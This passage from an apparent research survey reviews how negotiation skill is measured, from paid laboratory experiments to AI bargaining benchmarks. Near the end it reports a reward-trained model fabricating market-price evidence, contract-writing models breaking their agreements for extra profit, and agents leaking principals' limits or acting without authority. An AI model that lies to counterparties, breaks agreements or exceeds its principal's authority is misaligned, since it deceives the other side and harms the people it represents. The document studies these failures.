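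| Licence, maintenance and later contracts | 68 | 42 | 48 | 20 | 6 |

Both sides know that the best possible deal creates a surplus of 30, but the company doesn't know which package achieves it. It prices every package to give itself a surplus of exactly 20. The suppliers keep whatever is left, so they choose the package with the largest total surplus, and neither side has to reveal its values. If the company had to price each item separately, it would have to guess how to divide its 20 among the items, and claiming too much on maintenance would rule that item out.

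The experiment broadly confirmed the prediction. When bundles were allowed, participants who knew only the total surplus did nearly as well as those who knew everything. When they had to price items separately, they did about as badly as those who knew nothing, and reached even fewer agreements.

Knowing the surplus helped pairs agree when it was small, but when it was large, this knowledge led participants to hold out for their terms and risk a breakdown, partly because they disagreed about whether an equal split was fair. Concern for fairness did not affect participants who didn't know the surplus. This is good evidence for Smith's privacy condition, and it also means that telling participants more about the game may change what they want from it.

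Successful pairs tended to alternate offers, each moving halfway towards the other's last demand. This convention about concessions doesn't ensure an equal split, though an observer might mistake it for fairness. If the buyer of the machine has offered $460 and the seller has asked $540, they meet at $500. If the buyer's limit is $700 and the seller's is $450, the buyer then gains $200 and the seller gains $50.

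### The chip-trading game

Researchers can use the same payment method to compare people with AI systems on identical problems. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, recruited 216 people online for a trading game. Each game has three players and two, three or four colours of chip, and each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private value drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players know this range but not one another's values. They take turns proposing trades, such as four green chips for six red ones, until each has made three proposals. If both other players accept a proposal, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.

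Each participant played two games and received $4 for taking part, plus the increase in the value of their chips in one of the games, chosen at random. The average payment was $12.24. Qian and colleagues then gave the same starting positions to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to a Bayesian agent, a program written for the game. The agent keeps a list of the values the other players might have, removes those that conflict with their decisions, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. Each group had only one kind of player, so people never traded with machines.

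The benchmark was the highest total value that any distribution of the chips could produce without leaving a player worse off than at the start. Finding it requires knowing everyone's values, so no group could be expected to reach it. In the three-colour game, people reached 59% of the benchmark and GPT-4o reached 62%. Across all versions of the game, the Bayesian agents reached 74–80%, people and GPT-4o 54–69%, and Gemini 42–45%.

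GPT-4o achieved a total surplus similar to that of people, but it traded differently. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for and proposed trades that would benefit them. GPT-4o often offered far more chips than it requested, sometimes at a loss to itself, and the other copies of GPT-4o accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the others often refused.

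The total doesn't show this generosity, because one player's sacrifice is mostly another's gain and the sum includes both. Against a tougher opponent, the gain would go to someone else's principal. Qian and colleagues warn of this, but they never mixed their groups, so the size of the loss is unknown. The finding depended on the assigned values, because without them an observer who saw a player give five blue chips for one red chip couldn't tell whether the trade helped or hurt that player.

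Assigned values also let researchers look for missed opportunities. In one game, a player valued blue chips at $0.30 and red chips at $0.10, and gained $1.80 by trading nine red chips for nine blue. On the next turn, someone offered ten blue chips for ten red, which would have gained the player $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left. GPT-4o often committed its chips too early in this way. People more often turned down or overlooked gains that were still available.

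Some of these apparent mistakes may be reasonable. One player refused a trade worth $0.10, which Qian and colleagues count as an avoidable error. Since only one of the two games counted toward payment, the trade was worth five cents on average, and a participant might not think that worth the effort. It is doubtful that the dominance condition holds for such small amounts. Payments also couldn't fall below zero, so a player whose chips had lost value had no reason to avoid losing more. Neither problem affects the broad contrast between the styles of trading, but both make it risky to attribute every unclaimed cent to a lack of skill. The game has also been used elsewhere, including in a study of AI assistance with 243 people.

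### Role-plays scored in points

Business schools commonly teach negotiation with role-plays that score every outcome but don't pay students according to their scores. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapted such exercises into a benchmark and compared AI models with students at the end of an MBA negotiation course. In one exercise about a job offer, 23 pairs of students averaged 87.4% of the highest possible joint surplus. Pairs of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, reached 96.0%, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.0%.

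Students also negotiated directly with GPT-5. In one exercise they sold it a property, with price as the only issue and $200,000 of surplus to divide. Across 68 completed deals, students got 39.7% of the surplus and GPT-5 got 60.3%. GPT-5 had extra software for tracking offers and planning in half of these deals, and it won the larger share with or without it. In a second exercise, about hiring, students had just been coached on how to trade one issue against another. Across 40 deals, they got 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5, with the extra software, got 46.2%. That difference could easily be due to chance. The sample was large enough to make a medium or larger true difference unlikely, but not to rule out a small one.

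It is less clear what motivated the students. They received course credit, personal feedback and an assignment to analyse their own performance, and those who completed a deal entered a lottery for $200. None of these was a payment for points, so the exercise fails the saliency condition, at least for money. Dominance isn't guaranteed either, because without a reward tied to points, finishing quickly or being pleasant may have mattered more to the students. Privacy doesn't depend on payment, and the exercise provided it by giving each side confidential instructions. Non-satiation holds only if the students wanted more points for their own sake.

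Smith accepted that a make-believe profit can have "game value", and if that value rises with the score, it motivates participants in the same direction as money would. But Smith expected results obtained with make-believe profits to depend more than paid results on who runs the experiment, who takes part and how hard the task is.

Zhu and colleagues offer a stronger defence. They cite Camerer and Hogarth's 1999 review of 74 experiments, which found that average behaviour in bargaining hardly differed between zero, low and high performance pay, and argue that training matters more. This suggests that not paying for points may be a minor problem, but it doesn't settle what happens when the only cash prize goes to those who close a deal. The prize gave students a reason, which real sellers wouldn't have had, to accept a poor price from a stubborn buyer, and this could have enlarged GPT-5's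 advantage. The comparison also leaves out failed negotiations, 7 of 89 in the property sale and 4 of 55 in the hiring exercise. GPT-5 itself had no stake, since its payoffs were only text in its prompt.

### Discrepant values

The main objection to scoring negotiators by assigned values applies even when the experimenter pays them for every point. In *Discrepant Values and Measures of Negotiator Performance* (2000), Clyman and Tripp argue that negotiators may not be maximizing the values researchers think they are. In that case, "good performance may be judged poor, and vice-versa".

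Suppose a buyer and a seller have $250 of surplus to divide. The buyer likes money but dislikes getting more than the seller, and each dollar of lead feels like losing 60 cents. Each dollar the buyer takes beyond an equal split widens the lead by two dollars, which feels like losing $1.20, so the buyer's best outcome is $125. The experimenter would record that outcome as 50% of the surplus. A selfish buyer who settled for $150 when the seller would have given up $200 would score higher, at 60%, despite having done worse by their own standard.

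Judgements of efficiency can also be wrong. Suppose one deal pays 60 to the first party and 20 to the second, while another pays them 80 and 90. By the assigned values, the first deal is inefficient, since both parties would earn more under the second and their combined payoff would be 90 higher. But if the first party cares above all about beating the opponent, it would be worse off under the second deal, because it prefers a lead of 40 to a deficit of 10. The first deal may therefore be efficient by the parties' actual preferences.

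These errors also affect comparisons between groups. If a course makes students care more about keeping a good relationship, their scores may drop, and a researcher could conclude that the course made them worse negotiators. A course that makes students both more skilled and more generous could appear to have no effect.

Reputation is one plausible source of such errors. In 3,270 deals between AI models in the multi-issue exercises, Zhu and colleagues had another model rate each negotiator's suitability for repeat business. The better-rated side tended to get a smaller share of the surplus, by about 1.8 percentage points for a typical difference in ratings. A principal who expects to deal with the same supplier for years might gladly give up 1.8 points for a better reputation, but doing so would lower the score.

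The usual answer to the objection is to raise the pay, because a hundred dollars might outweigh a participant's sense of fairness even if one dollar can't. This answer is hard to refute, so it proves little by itself. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, notes that every experiment tests a theory together with auxiliary assumptions, including that the payoffs are "adequate". Whenever participants depart from the theory, a defender of the theory can say that the payoffs were too low.

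Experiments that vary the stakes can test whether higher pay makes people act on their assigned values, and the results so far don't suggest that it does. The review of 74 experiments found that stakes had little effect in bargaining, and in the study of three-item negotiations, fairness caused more trouble when the surplus was large. This may be because raising the stakes makes an unequal division more unequal, even though it also makes fairness more expensive. Higher pay should work better against boredom and reluctance to make an effort, which don't grow with the prize.

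Anonymity and private payoffs have worked better. They seem to have removed the concern for fairness in Bochet and colleagues' experiment when participants didn't know the surplus. Yet in the chip game, strangers who couldn't see each other's values and had almost no reputation to protect still favoured trades of one chip for one. The results may differ because the players in the chip game could count chips. People who can't compare payoffs can still follow a norm about something visible, even when a trade of five chips for five gives one player $3.00 and the other $0.50.

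It isn't clear that these players valued fairness, either. Qian and colleagues suggest that the players may have made fair offers because they expected others to reject lopsided ones. When asked about their strategy, 112 players described maximizing profit and 56 described a collaborative approach, with some describing both. Neither answer was related to how much they earned.

Researchers can also measure these other motives and account for them. Bochet and colleagues tested their participants' attitudes to risk and fairness separately, and estimated that these attitudes were the main obstacle to full efficiency when the parties were well informed. Measuring them is the most direct reply to Clyman and Tripp, because it replaces an assumption about what people want with data. But it makes the method less appealing, because the evaluator no longer knows the participants' values exactly and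 has to estimate part of them. The estimate also may not carry over to other settings, since the concern for fairness that disrupted well-informed negotiations had no effect when the surplus was unknown.

Paid experiments therefore show how much money a group left unclaimed more reliably than they show how well its members negotiated. If a group leaves 40% of the money unclaimed, we can measure that loss whatever its members wanted, but calling them poor negotiators assumes that money was their goal. That assumption is safest when they couldn't compare payoffs and the sums were worth the effort.

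### Principals who don't know their own values

A laboratory result is useful to someone who employs a negotiator only if it holds outside the laboratory. Smith called this condition parallelism and treated it as something to test. If someone complained that an experiment was unrealistic, Smith would ask whether the missing feature was part of the theory being tested, and whether any evidence from outside the laboratory showed that it mattered. Smith considered the complaint "pure speculation" without such evidence.

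These experiments fail that test in one respect, because participants can read their values off a card and real principals can't. The people in Ellis and Huang's study left much of what they wanted out of their instructions, and Anthropic's trading agents fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they served. A person looking for a flat may not know how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth to them until they have seen several flats, and may change their mind during the negotiation. Zhu and colleagues accept that real negotiations often involve ambiguous preferences and suggest exercises with ambiguous payoffs as a next step.

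An induced-value experiment therefore measures how well a negotiator pursues an aim that is already precise. That is close to the real task when a firm buys a standard part at a known resale margin. But for the person looking for a flat, much of a good agent's work would be finding out what they want, and the experiment doesn't test this because the values are already written on the card.

Experimenters could bring back part of the problem by giving the card to a principal, who must brief an agent in their own words and whose pay depends on the resulting deal. This would show how much value is lost in the briefing, but the principal would still know exactly what early delivery was worth before the talks began.

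## Benchmarks in which the evaluator writes both parties' preferences

When software plays both parties, the evaluator does not need payments or value cards. For example, the evaluator can instruct one language model to buy a machine for at most $700 and another to sell it for at least $450. These instructions fully define what the two parties want, so the evaluator can score any deal exactly. The evaluator can also repeat the negotiation thousands of times.

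Assigning written preferences to models avoids several problems with paid participants. Nobody has to find the task worth the effort, and a taste for equal splits can't make the assigned values wrong, because no person with other preferences is playing the role. If a model playing the buyer gives money away, it has done its task badly, whereas a participant who did the same may have preferred to. Clyman and Tripp's objection therefore doesn't apply within such a benchmark, but it does apply when someone uses the results to choose an agent for a real buyer, who may care about things the prompts left out. The benchmark measures how well a model pursues a given aim, but not whether any real person has that aim, while a paid experiment at least records what some people did with money at stake.

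### What a score of 0.8 means

With both limits written down, the buyer who got the machine for $500 with late delivery has a definite score, which is the share of the surplus that the buyer won:

(700 − 500) / (700 − 450) = 0.8

The seller's score is 0.2. Several benchmarks use this formula under different names.

When price is the only issue, every agreement inside the zone is Pareto-efficient, so the parties can waste value only by failing to agree. A low score on a deal therefore isn't a sign of waste. If the price rises from $500 to $690, the buyer's score falls from 0.8 to 0.04 and the seller's rises by the same amount.

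The same is true without prices if the evaluator gives the parties exactly opposed values. Suppose two people are choosing a meeting time from three free slots. One values the slots at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the other at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Any change of slot that is better for one is worse for the other, so all three slots are efficient. Tests of this kind measure who gains, but not whether an agent can find a trade that helps both sides.

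### TERMS-Bench and its rule-bound counterparty

Zhang and colleagues used price negotiations from TERMS-Bench, a benchmark they published in May 2026, to show how little the deal rate reveals. The counterparty is a program whose rules the evaluator knows in full. At the start of each negotiation, the program draws a hidden type consisting of a reservation value, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The model under test is given its own limit and must infer the hidden type from the program's prices and messages.

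The program never accepts a price beyond its limit. Within the limit, it is more likely to accept when the offer is better, its urgency is greater or the deadline is closer. When it makes a counter-offer, it closes a fraction of the gap between its last price and its limit, plus or minus random noise. If it is selling the machine with a limit of $450 and last asked $650, a fraction of 0.2 brings the next price to about $610. The fraction is larger for urgent and conciliatory counterparties and smaller for aggressive ones, and it also depends on the agent's recent concessions. A language model, GPT-5.2, then puts the move into words but can't change it.

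Zhang and colleagues wrote six versions of the program, which they call families.

| Family | What mainly drives its prices | Its messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Its hidden type | Give honest hints about its stance |
| Taciturn | Its hidden type | Give few hints |
| Expressive | The agent's recent behaviour | Give honest hints about its stance |
| Strategic | The agent's recent behaviour | Give few hints |
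| Stochastic | Type and behaviour, with heavy noise | Give weak hints |
| Adversarial | Hardball rules, usually with an aggressive stance | Apply pressure |

Each family appears in ordinary negotiations where a deal is possible, in similar ones with a more urgent counterparty, and in ones where no deal is possible. Each combination has 100 negotiations, for a total of 1,800, and every model faced the same draws.

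Twelve of the thirteen models were leading systems in spring 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 31B, Grok 4.20, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi K2.6 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. The thirteenth was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that served as a reference.

The main score, surplus efficiency, is the average share of the surplus that a model won in negotiations where a deal was possible, counting each failure to agree as zero. It equals the agreement rate times the average share the model won when it reached a deal. Where the rest of the surplus went can be calculated from the same two numbers, and the last two columns of the table follow from the first two.

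| Model | Agreement rate | Share given agreement | Surplus efficiency | Lost in failed deals | Won by the counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 | 0.007 | 0.299 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 | 0.049 | 0.265 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.008 | 0.386 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.001 | 0.477 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.478 | 0.333 |

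"Surplus efficiency" is a misleading name because the score counts only one party's gains. For every model except GPT-4o-mini, nearly all the surplus it failed to win went to the other party. Doubao produced the highest total surplus but ranks twelfth because the other party's share doesn't count. GLM-5.1 bargained hardest, and compared with Opus 4.6, it lost slightly more from the deals this prevented than it gained from better prices. When no deal could benefit both parties, only Qwen3.6-Plus ever made one, in 0.17% of cases.

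More information about the counterparty often didn't help the models. All thirteen won less when the messages gave honest hints about the counterparty's stance than when they gave few hints. The difference ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to needless concessions after friendly messages and disrupted play after threatening ones. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about the hidden types but came ninth in surplus.

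### Splitting the shortfall

Since they know all the counterparty's rules, Zhang and colleagues can calculate a reference policy, the way of bargaining that earns the most on average against this program. To find out why models fall short of it, they ran them in three conditions. In the first the model had no help. In the second it received the correct probability of each hidden type, given the evidence so far. In the third it learned the type itself. If U is the average gain, the shortfall splits as follows:

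U(reference) − U(no help) = [U(probabilities) − U(no help)] + [U(type) − U(probabilities)] + [U(reference) − U(type)]

The three brackets stand for inference, uncertainty and control. Suppose a model gains $100 without help, $110 when given the probabilities and $140 when told the type, while the reference policy gains $150. Of the $50 shortfall, $10 is due to poor inference, $30 to uncertainty that remains even after correct inference, and $10 to poor control, meaning that the model bargained badly even when it knew the type.

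For GPT-4o-mini, control made up 98% of the shortfall. For Opus 4.6, the split was 18% inference, 53% uncertainty and 29% control. For Opus 4.7, inference made up 1% and uncertainty 130%, so the model did better than the reference policy once it knew the type. This is possible because Zhang and colleagues calculated the reference policy on a simplified, discretised version of the game, so it isn't a strict upper limit on performance.

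The inference figure measures how much a model gained from receiving the correct probabilities. A model may gain nothing either because its own guesses were already good or because it can't use probabilities. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the correct probabilities than without them.

### An optimum that holds only inside the simulator

Zhang and colleagues call the reference policy "simulator-relative" and make no claim that it is the best way to bargain with people. Opus 4.6 reached 76% of the reference result with a share of 0.694, so the reference policy must win roughly nine tenths of the surplus. Few negotiators could expect that much from a capable opponent, but the reference policy can win it because the program it bargains with walks away only from offers beyond its limit. A buyer facing the $450 seller could keep its offers barely above $450 and risk nothing except running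 out of rounds. A human seller might take offence and leave, or sell to somebody else. Against such a seller, a model that concedes earlier could do better than the reference policy, and the order of the models could change.

To test whether the ranking holds with more realistic prices, Zhang and colleagues replaced the invented price ranges with price histories for 831 products sold on Amazon and reran eleven of the models. The new ranking closely matched the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on made-up prices. But the counterparty program stayed the same, so the test doesn't show whether the ranking would hold against other opponents.

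### Luck, skill and process scores

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, also from May 2026, scores both how an agent bargained and what it obtained. In one task the agent buys a product, and in the other it schedules a meeting for its user. The scheduling prompt gives the user's value for each time slot, and the other person's agent has the inverse values. In both tasks, any agreement within the zone of possible agreement is therefore efficient.

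Outcome optimality is 1 for the feasible outcome the principal likes best, 0 for the one the counterparty likes best, and proportional in between. The $500 price scores 0.8. The middle of the three meeting slots described earlier gives the first person a score of (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 0.43.

An agent can reach a good outcome by luck, so Microsoft added a score for due diligence. A fixed procedure sets out what a reasonable agent would do at each step, such as looking up relevant information, opening with a position that favours its principal, and conceding only after better options have run out. The due diligence score is the share of the agent's decisions that match this procedure. Microsoft then sorts each negotiation by whether the outcome score and the due diligence score each reach 0.5.

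| | Diligence below 0.5 | Diligence 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 0.5 or more | Lucky | Robust |
| Outcome below 0.5 | Negligent | Ineffective |

An agent that accepted a seller's first price of $500 would get the same outcome score as one that checked what similar machines cost, opened at $460 and settled at $500, but the first would be lucky and the second robust.

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, always with Gemini 3 Flash as the counterparty. The agents completed nearly every task, but in shopping all four scored at or near zero for outcome. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of those negotiations, and the other three were ineffective in roughly 90%. The agents did better in scheduling, where every model was robust in more than half of the tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 90%. Scheduling outcomes still averaged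 below the midpoint, so many of the good outcomes must have been only just good, or the bad ones very bad. Explicitly telling the agents to push for the best result raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.12 in shopping and 0.21 in scheduling, but barely affected GPT-4.1.

Microsoft describes the agents as leaving value on the table. In these tasks, the agents gave that value to the other side, which was bad for their users but did not reduce the total value to both parties.

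The process score is useful when preferences are hidden, because an evaluator can check whether a negotiator opened favourably and conceded slowly without knowing the counterparty's limit. The evaluator still needs the principal's values, and has to stipulate what a competent negotiator does instead of stipulating the counterparty's limit. The shopping results suggest that this standard misses something important. Three models followed it most of the time and still gave away almost everything, so either the opponent was unusually hard to move or the procedure leaves out the skills that matter. Microsoft interprets the pattern as a gap in capability, which is plausible, but the scores alone don't rule out the other explanations.

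Microsoft also concedes that the outcome score treats all counterparties alike, even though a user may not want an agent to bargain hard with a senior executive for the best time slot.

### Tests in which the parties can waste value

To measure waste, a benchmark needs at least two issues that matter differently to the two sides. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a simple test in which two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. One values each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the other has the reverse values. If they split both goods evenly, each gets 50·2 + 50·1 = 150, for a total of 300. If each takes all of the good it prefers, each gets 200, for a total of 400. The even split looks fair, but it yields only 75% of the possible total and leaves both agents worse off.

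Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, built a large benchmark called AgenticPay on the same principle. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flat rentals, and agents negotiate terms such as delivery speed, return policy or length of lease along with the price. If V is what the buyer would pay on basic terms, C is the seller's cost, and B and S are the values that the other terms have for buyer and seller, then their gains are

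buyer: V − p + B
seller: p − C + S

The sum is V − C + B + S. The price p cancels, so only the other terms can change the total.

For the machine, early delivery is worth $120 to the buyer and costs the seller $50, so the largest possible total surplus is 700 − 450 + 120 − 50 = $320. The deal at $500 with late delivery produces $250, or 78% of that. The buyer gets 0.625 of the maximum and the seller gets 0.156. The buyer's score of 0.8 on price does not show that the deal missed more than a fifth of the possible surplus.

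AgenticPay's overall score includes four times the product of these two shares, which rewards both efficiency and equality. This term is 0.39 for the $500 deal and 1 for early delivery at $660. The score also includes bonuses for closing and for closing early, so it is hard to interpret on its own. Separate counts of deals that are close to the Pareto frontier and deals that are also fair are clearer. Liu and colleagues count a deal as close to the frontier if it comes within 0.05 of the maximum total, and as fair too if the product of the shares is at least 0.20. On the frontier, this means that neither side takes more than about 72% of the total. Early delivery at $585, which left both parties better off than the original deal, is on the frontier but just misses the fairness cut-off, with a product of 0.195.

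The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which all date from the first half of 2026, and two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B. Each played both sides. Negotiations timed out in at most 8.2% of cases, but the average deal produced only 57–67% of the possible surplus. Sonnet 4.6 came close to the frontier most often, in 21.2% of its deals, but many of those were lopsided. At most 8.9% of any model's deals were both fair and efficient. GPT-5.4 came close to the frontier in only 14.5% of its deals, but its rate of deals that were also fair was almost the same as Sonnet 4.6's, so efficient deals aren't necessarily fair.

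Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to negotiate but not to create value. The size of the shortfall supports this, though some of it may be unavoidable because the agents are told to keep their preferences secret. AgenticPay compares the models with the full-information maximum, which even ideal bargainers may not be able to reach.

### An equilibrium as the yardstick

The supply-chain study *When LLM Agents Negotiate* replaces the full-information benchmark with a game-theoretic equilibrium, in which each party makes its best offers given what it can infer. A buyer orders q units for a total payment T and resells them at $60 each. Production costs the seller $30 a unit. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knows which. T cancels out when the two parties' profits are added, as the price does in AgenticPay, so it affects only how they divide the surplus.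 The size of the surplus depends on q.

The study ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the strongest of which were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In the main experiment, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, the models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the best possible surplus. About 63% of the missing surplus came from poorly chosen terms in otherwise sound deals, 24% from failures to agree and 12% from deals that lost one side money. The agents had instructions to refuse such deals. The flagship models never accepted one, but the weakest tier did in 19.2% of negotiations, mostly because of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study without a reasoning mode.

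The models also took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in equilibrium. The prompts stated how much each round of delay would shrink the parties' gains, and after this discount the models kept 66% of the best possible surplus, compared with 96% in equilibrium. This loss depends on a discount that the evaluator chose, just as the evaluator chose the preferences. A round between two language models takes seconds, and the study presents the discounted figure as a stress test.

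An equilibrium predicts what rational parties would do, which isn't the same as what would be good for either of them. When the prompts made the buyer much less patient than the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share of the surplus was about 13%, but the models playing buyer got 40%. That result was better for the buyer's principal and worse for the seller's than the equilibrium.

In all these tests, the evaluator knows a deal's value once the parties have signed it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its ContractSim benchmark, two models write a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over several weeks of changing prices, spoilage and lost deliveries. The evaluator values a contract by translating it into formal constraints and calculating each side's expected gain if both comply. When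 conditions were highly uncertain, only three of nine pairings of models wrote contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. The models also broke their contracts for extra profit in 16–90% of runs against a cooperative partner, which a benchmark that scores deals at signing would miss.

### Duties to a simulated principal

Unlike the earlier benchmarks, which give agents instructions but no principal, SovereignNegotiation-Bench (Liu, *Faithful Delegates?*, 2026) adds a simulated principal and scores the agent on duties taken from agency law. Loyalty forbids accepting a deal worse than the principal's limit. Obedience requires the agent to ask before it exceeds its authority, and confidentiality requires it not to reveal the principal's limit, weaknesses or sensitive facts. An agent achieves what Liu calls faithful success if it breaches none of these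 duties and reaches the right result, which in a tenth of the scenarios is no deal. Liu reports candour and diligence separately.

The principal and the counterparty are both scripts. The principal lets the agent accept good offers without approval, requires approval for those closer to the limit, and may refuse to release certain documents. In 30% of situations, it tightens the limit on the third turn. The counterparty's offers depend on what the agent reveals. If the agent states its principal's limit, the counterparty offers exactly that and won't change its offer. In the sale of the machine, an agent that mentioned the $700 limit would pay $700, and the buyer would lose its $200 gain.

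Liu built 252 situations, each in seven versions that differed in the counterparty's tactics, and set some aside for development. On the 1,435 test scenarios, a careful rule-based agent succeeded 92% of the time and won 0.70 of the surplus available to a faithful agent. When Liu added one sentence disclosing the limit and changed nothing else, the surplus it won fell to zero.

Among 17 open-weight models from 2025 and 2026, faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%, with Gemma 4 26B scoring highest. The share of negotiations in which a model disclosed the limit ranged from 2% to 80%. Ranking the models by deal rate gave a similar order to ranking them by faithful success (rank correlation 0.90), but the deal rate was a poor guide to individual deals, since 48% of the 13,755 agreements involved at least one breach. Liu tested no proprietary models and switched off extended reasoning where the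 models allowed it, or set it low, so the figures probably understate what the best agents of the time could do.

How much an agent loses by disclosing its limit depends on the counterparty's script. Liu intended the scripted counterparty to be harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. The evaluator can identify breaches from the log regardless of the loss, so the duties are easier to apply to real negotiations than the surplus scores. To check a transcript for an unauthorised acceptance or a disclosed limit, an evaluator would need the principal's instructions but not the counterparty's preferences.

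The simulated principal always knows its limit and answers every question consistently, which real people may not do. The benchmark therefore doesn't test how well an agent helps someone who is still unsure what they want.

### The counterparty's part in the score

Every score in these benchmarks depends on both the agent and its opponent, so none measures the agent's bargaining ability alone. In the supply-chain study, GPT-5.2 as a buyer won 38% of the surplus against a copy of itself, 43% against Gemini 3 Pro, 52% against the weaker GPT-5-mini and 66% against Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max looked like the strongest buyer in the study because it won 91% against a copy of itself, but much of that came from its soft bargaining as a seller. It kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other two flagship models.

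Scores differ even more between two versions of the same test. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted Microsoft's shopping task and kept its scoring formula. GPT-4.1 scored close to zero in the original and 0.804 in the adaptation. GPT-5.5, which is newer than any model in Microsoft's test, scored 0.985 in the adaptation. GPT-4.1's higher score can't come from better bargaining ability, since the model is the same. The adaptation used different software and more than one opponent, and the published results don't show which change mattered. Until someone finds out, people shouldn't use either score to choose an agent for real purchases.

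Evaluators have handled this dependence on the opponent in different ways, each with a drawback. A scripted counterparty makes results comparable between models, but agents can score well by exploiting the script. A single language model is a less predictable opponent, and the scores then depend on that model's habits. If each model negotiates with a copy of itself, the result measures the pair, and one side's weakness can look like the other's strength. Testing each agent against many different opponents and reporting the results separately would be more informative than any of these, but it requires more runs and doesn't settle which opponents a real principal will meet.

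### When the score becomes the reward

A developer can also train a model on such a score, and then any gap between the written preferences and what people want affects the agent's behaviour. In August 2026, Hua and colleagues used a method called SocialRL to train Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, on six negotiation tasks. They rewarded it only for the final outcome. In the shopping task, the reward was the buyer's share of the surplus, so the $500 price would earn 0.8.

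Training raised the model's score in the shopping task from 0.174 to 0.838, slightly above GPT-4.1's. Before training, its average opening offer was 96% of its own limit, and 62% of its first messages revealed that limit or its budget. Afterwards it opened at 36% of the limit and almost never revealed it. These changes help a buyer, but the buyer's and seller's shares add up to 1 in every deal, and the untrained model could already close deals, so the gain must have come largely from the simulated seller's share. If developers trained buyers and sellers equally well on this reward, the average score per deal would stay at one half.

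Training on the scheduling task seems to have increased wasted value while improving the score. Hua and colleagues had no matching figures for the untrained model, so they compared the trained one with a version trained only on shopping. Meetings at the user's best available time rose from 16% to 38%, but the share of negotiations that ended with any meeting fell from 92% to 74%. Because the parties' values are opposed, they waste value only when they fail to agree. The reward didn't capture this waste because it gives the user zero both for no meeting and for the worst available slot.

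In tasks with several issues, a higher score can reflect a better trade for both sides. The trained model's score in a job negotiation rose from 0.479 to 0.594. But the reward counts only the agent's own result, so the score doesn't show how much of the increase was new value and how much came out of the other side's share.

The model also learned to make things up. In a task based on second-hand listings, Hua and colleagues first trained it to imitate example negotiations and then trained it on the reward. After the imitation stage, the share of its messages as buyer that cited market prices or comparable items rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The task contains no such information, so some of these references were false, which Hua and colleagues count as a limitation. The reward depended only on the final price, so a lie that lowered the price was rewarded as much as an honest argument that did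 the same. Many buyers would object to an agent that lies for them, but the preferences the evaluator wrote for them included only money.

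## How well simulated principals match real people

In the benchmarks above, the agents bargain for invented people. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent would serve real people can have a language model imitate them instead of recruiting them for every test. Such a simulated principal can have up to three roles, and it can fail in any of them.

A simulated principal may have to give the agent its preferences. The buyer of the machine forgot to mention that early delivery was worth another $120, but a model working from a complete profile would probably include it. During the negotiation, the simulated principal may answer questions, approve offers and react to mistakes, perhaps more patiently than a real buyer would. Afterwards it may judge the result, and even a model that writes exactly like the buyer can judge wrongly, for example by calling late delivery at $500 a success when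 the real buyer would be annoyed.

### People and simulators on the same tasks

The most detailed comparison uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline or an online shop. A language model with written instructions normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer from the same instructions, covering all 165 tasks three times, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

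Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them cover the customer's behaviour, and compare how often a simulator does something (M) with how often people do it (H):

100 · 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score falls as the agent's success rate with the simulator differs more from its success rate with people, and the sixth falls as the simulator's ratings of a conversation differ more from human ratings. Comparing the groups of people with one another shows what score to expect from a perfect imitation. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator.

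| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information given per message | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
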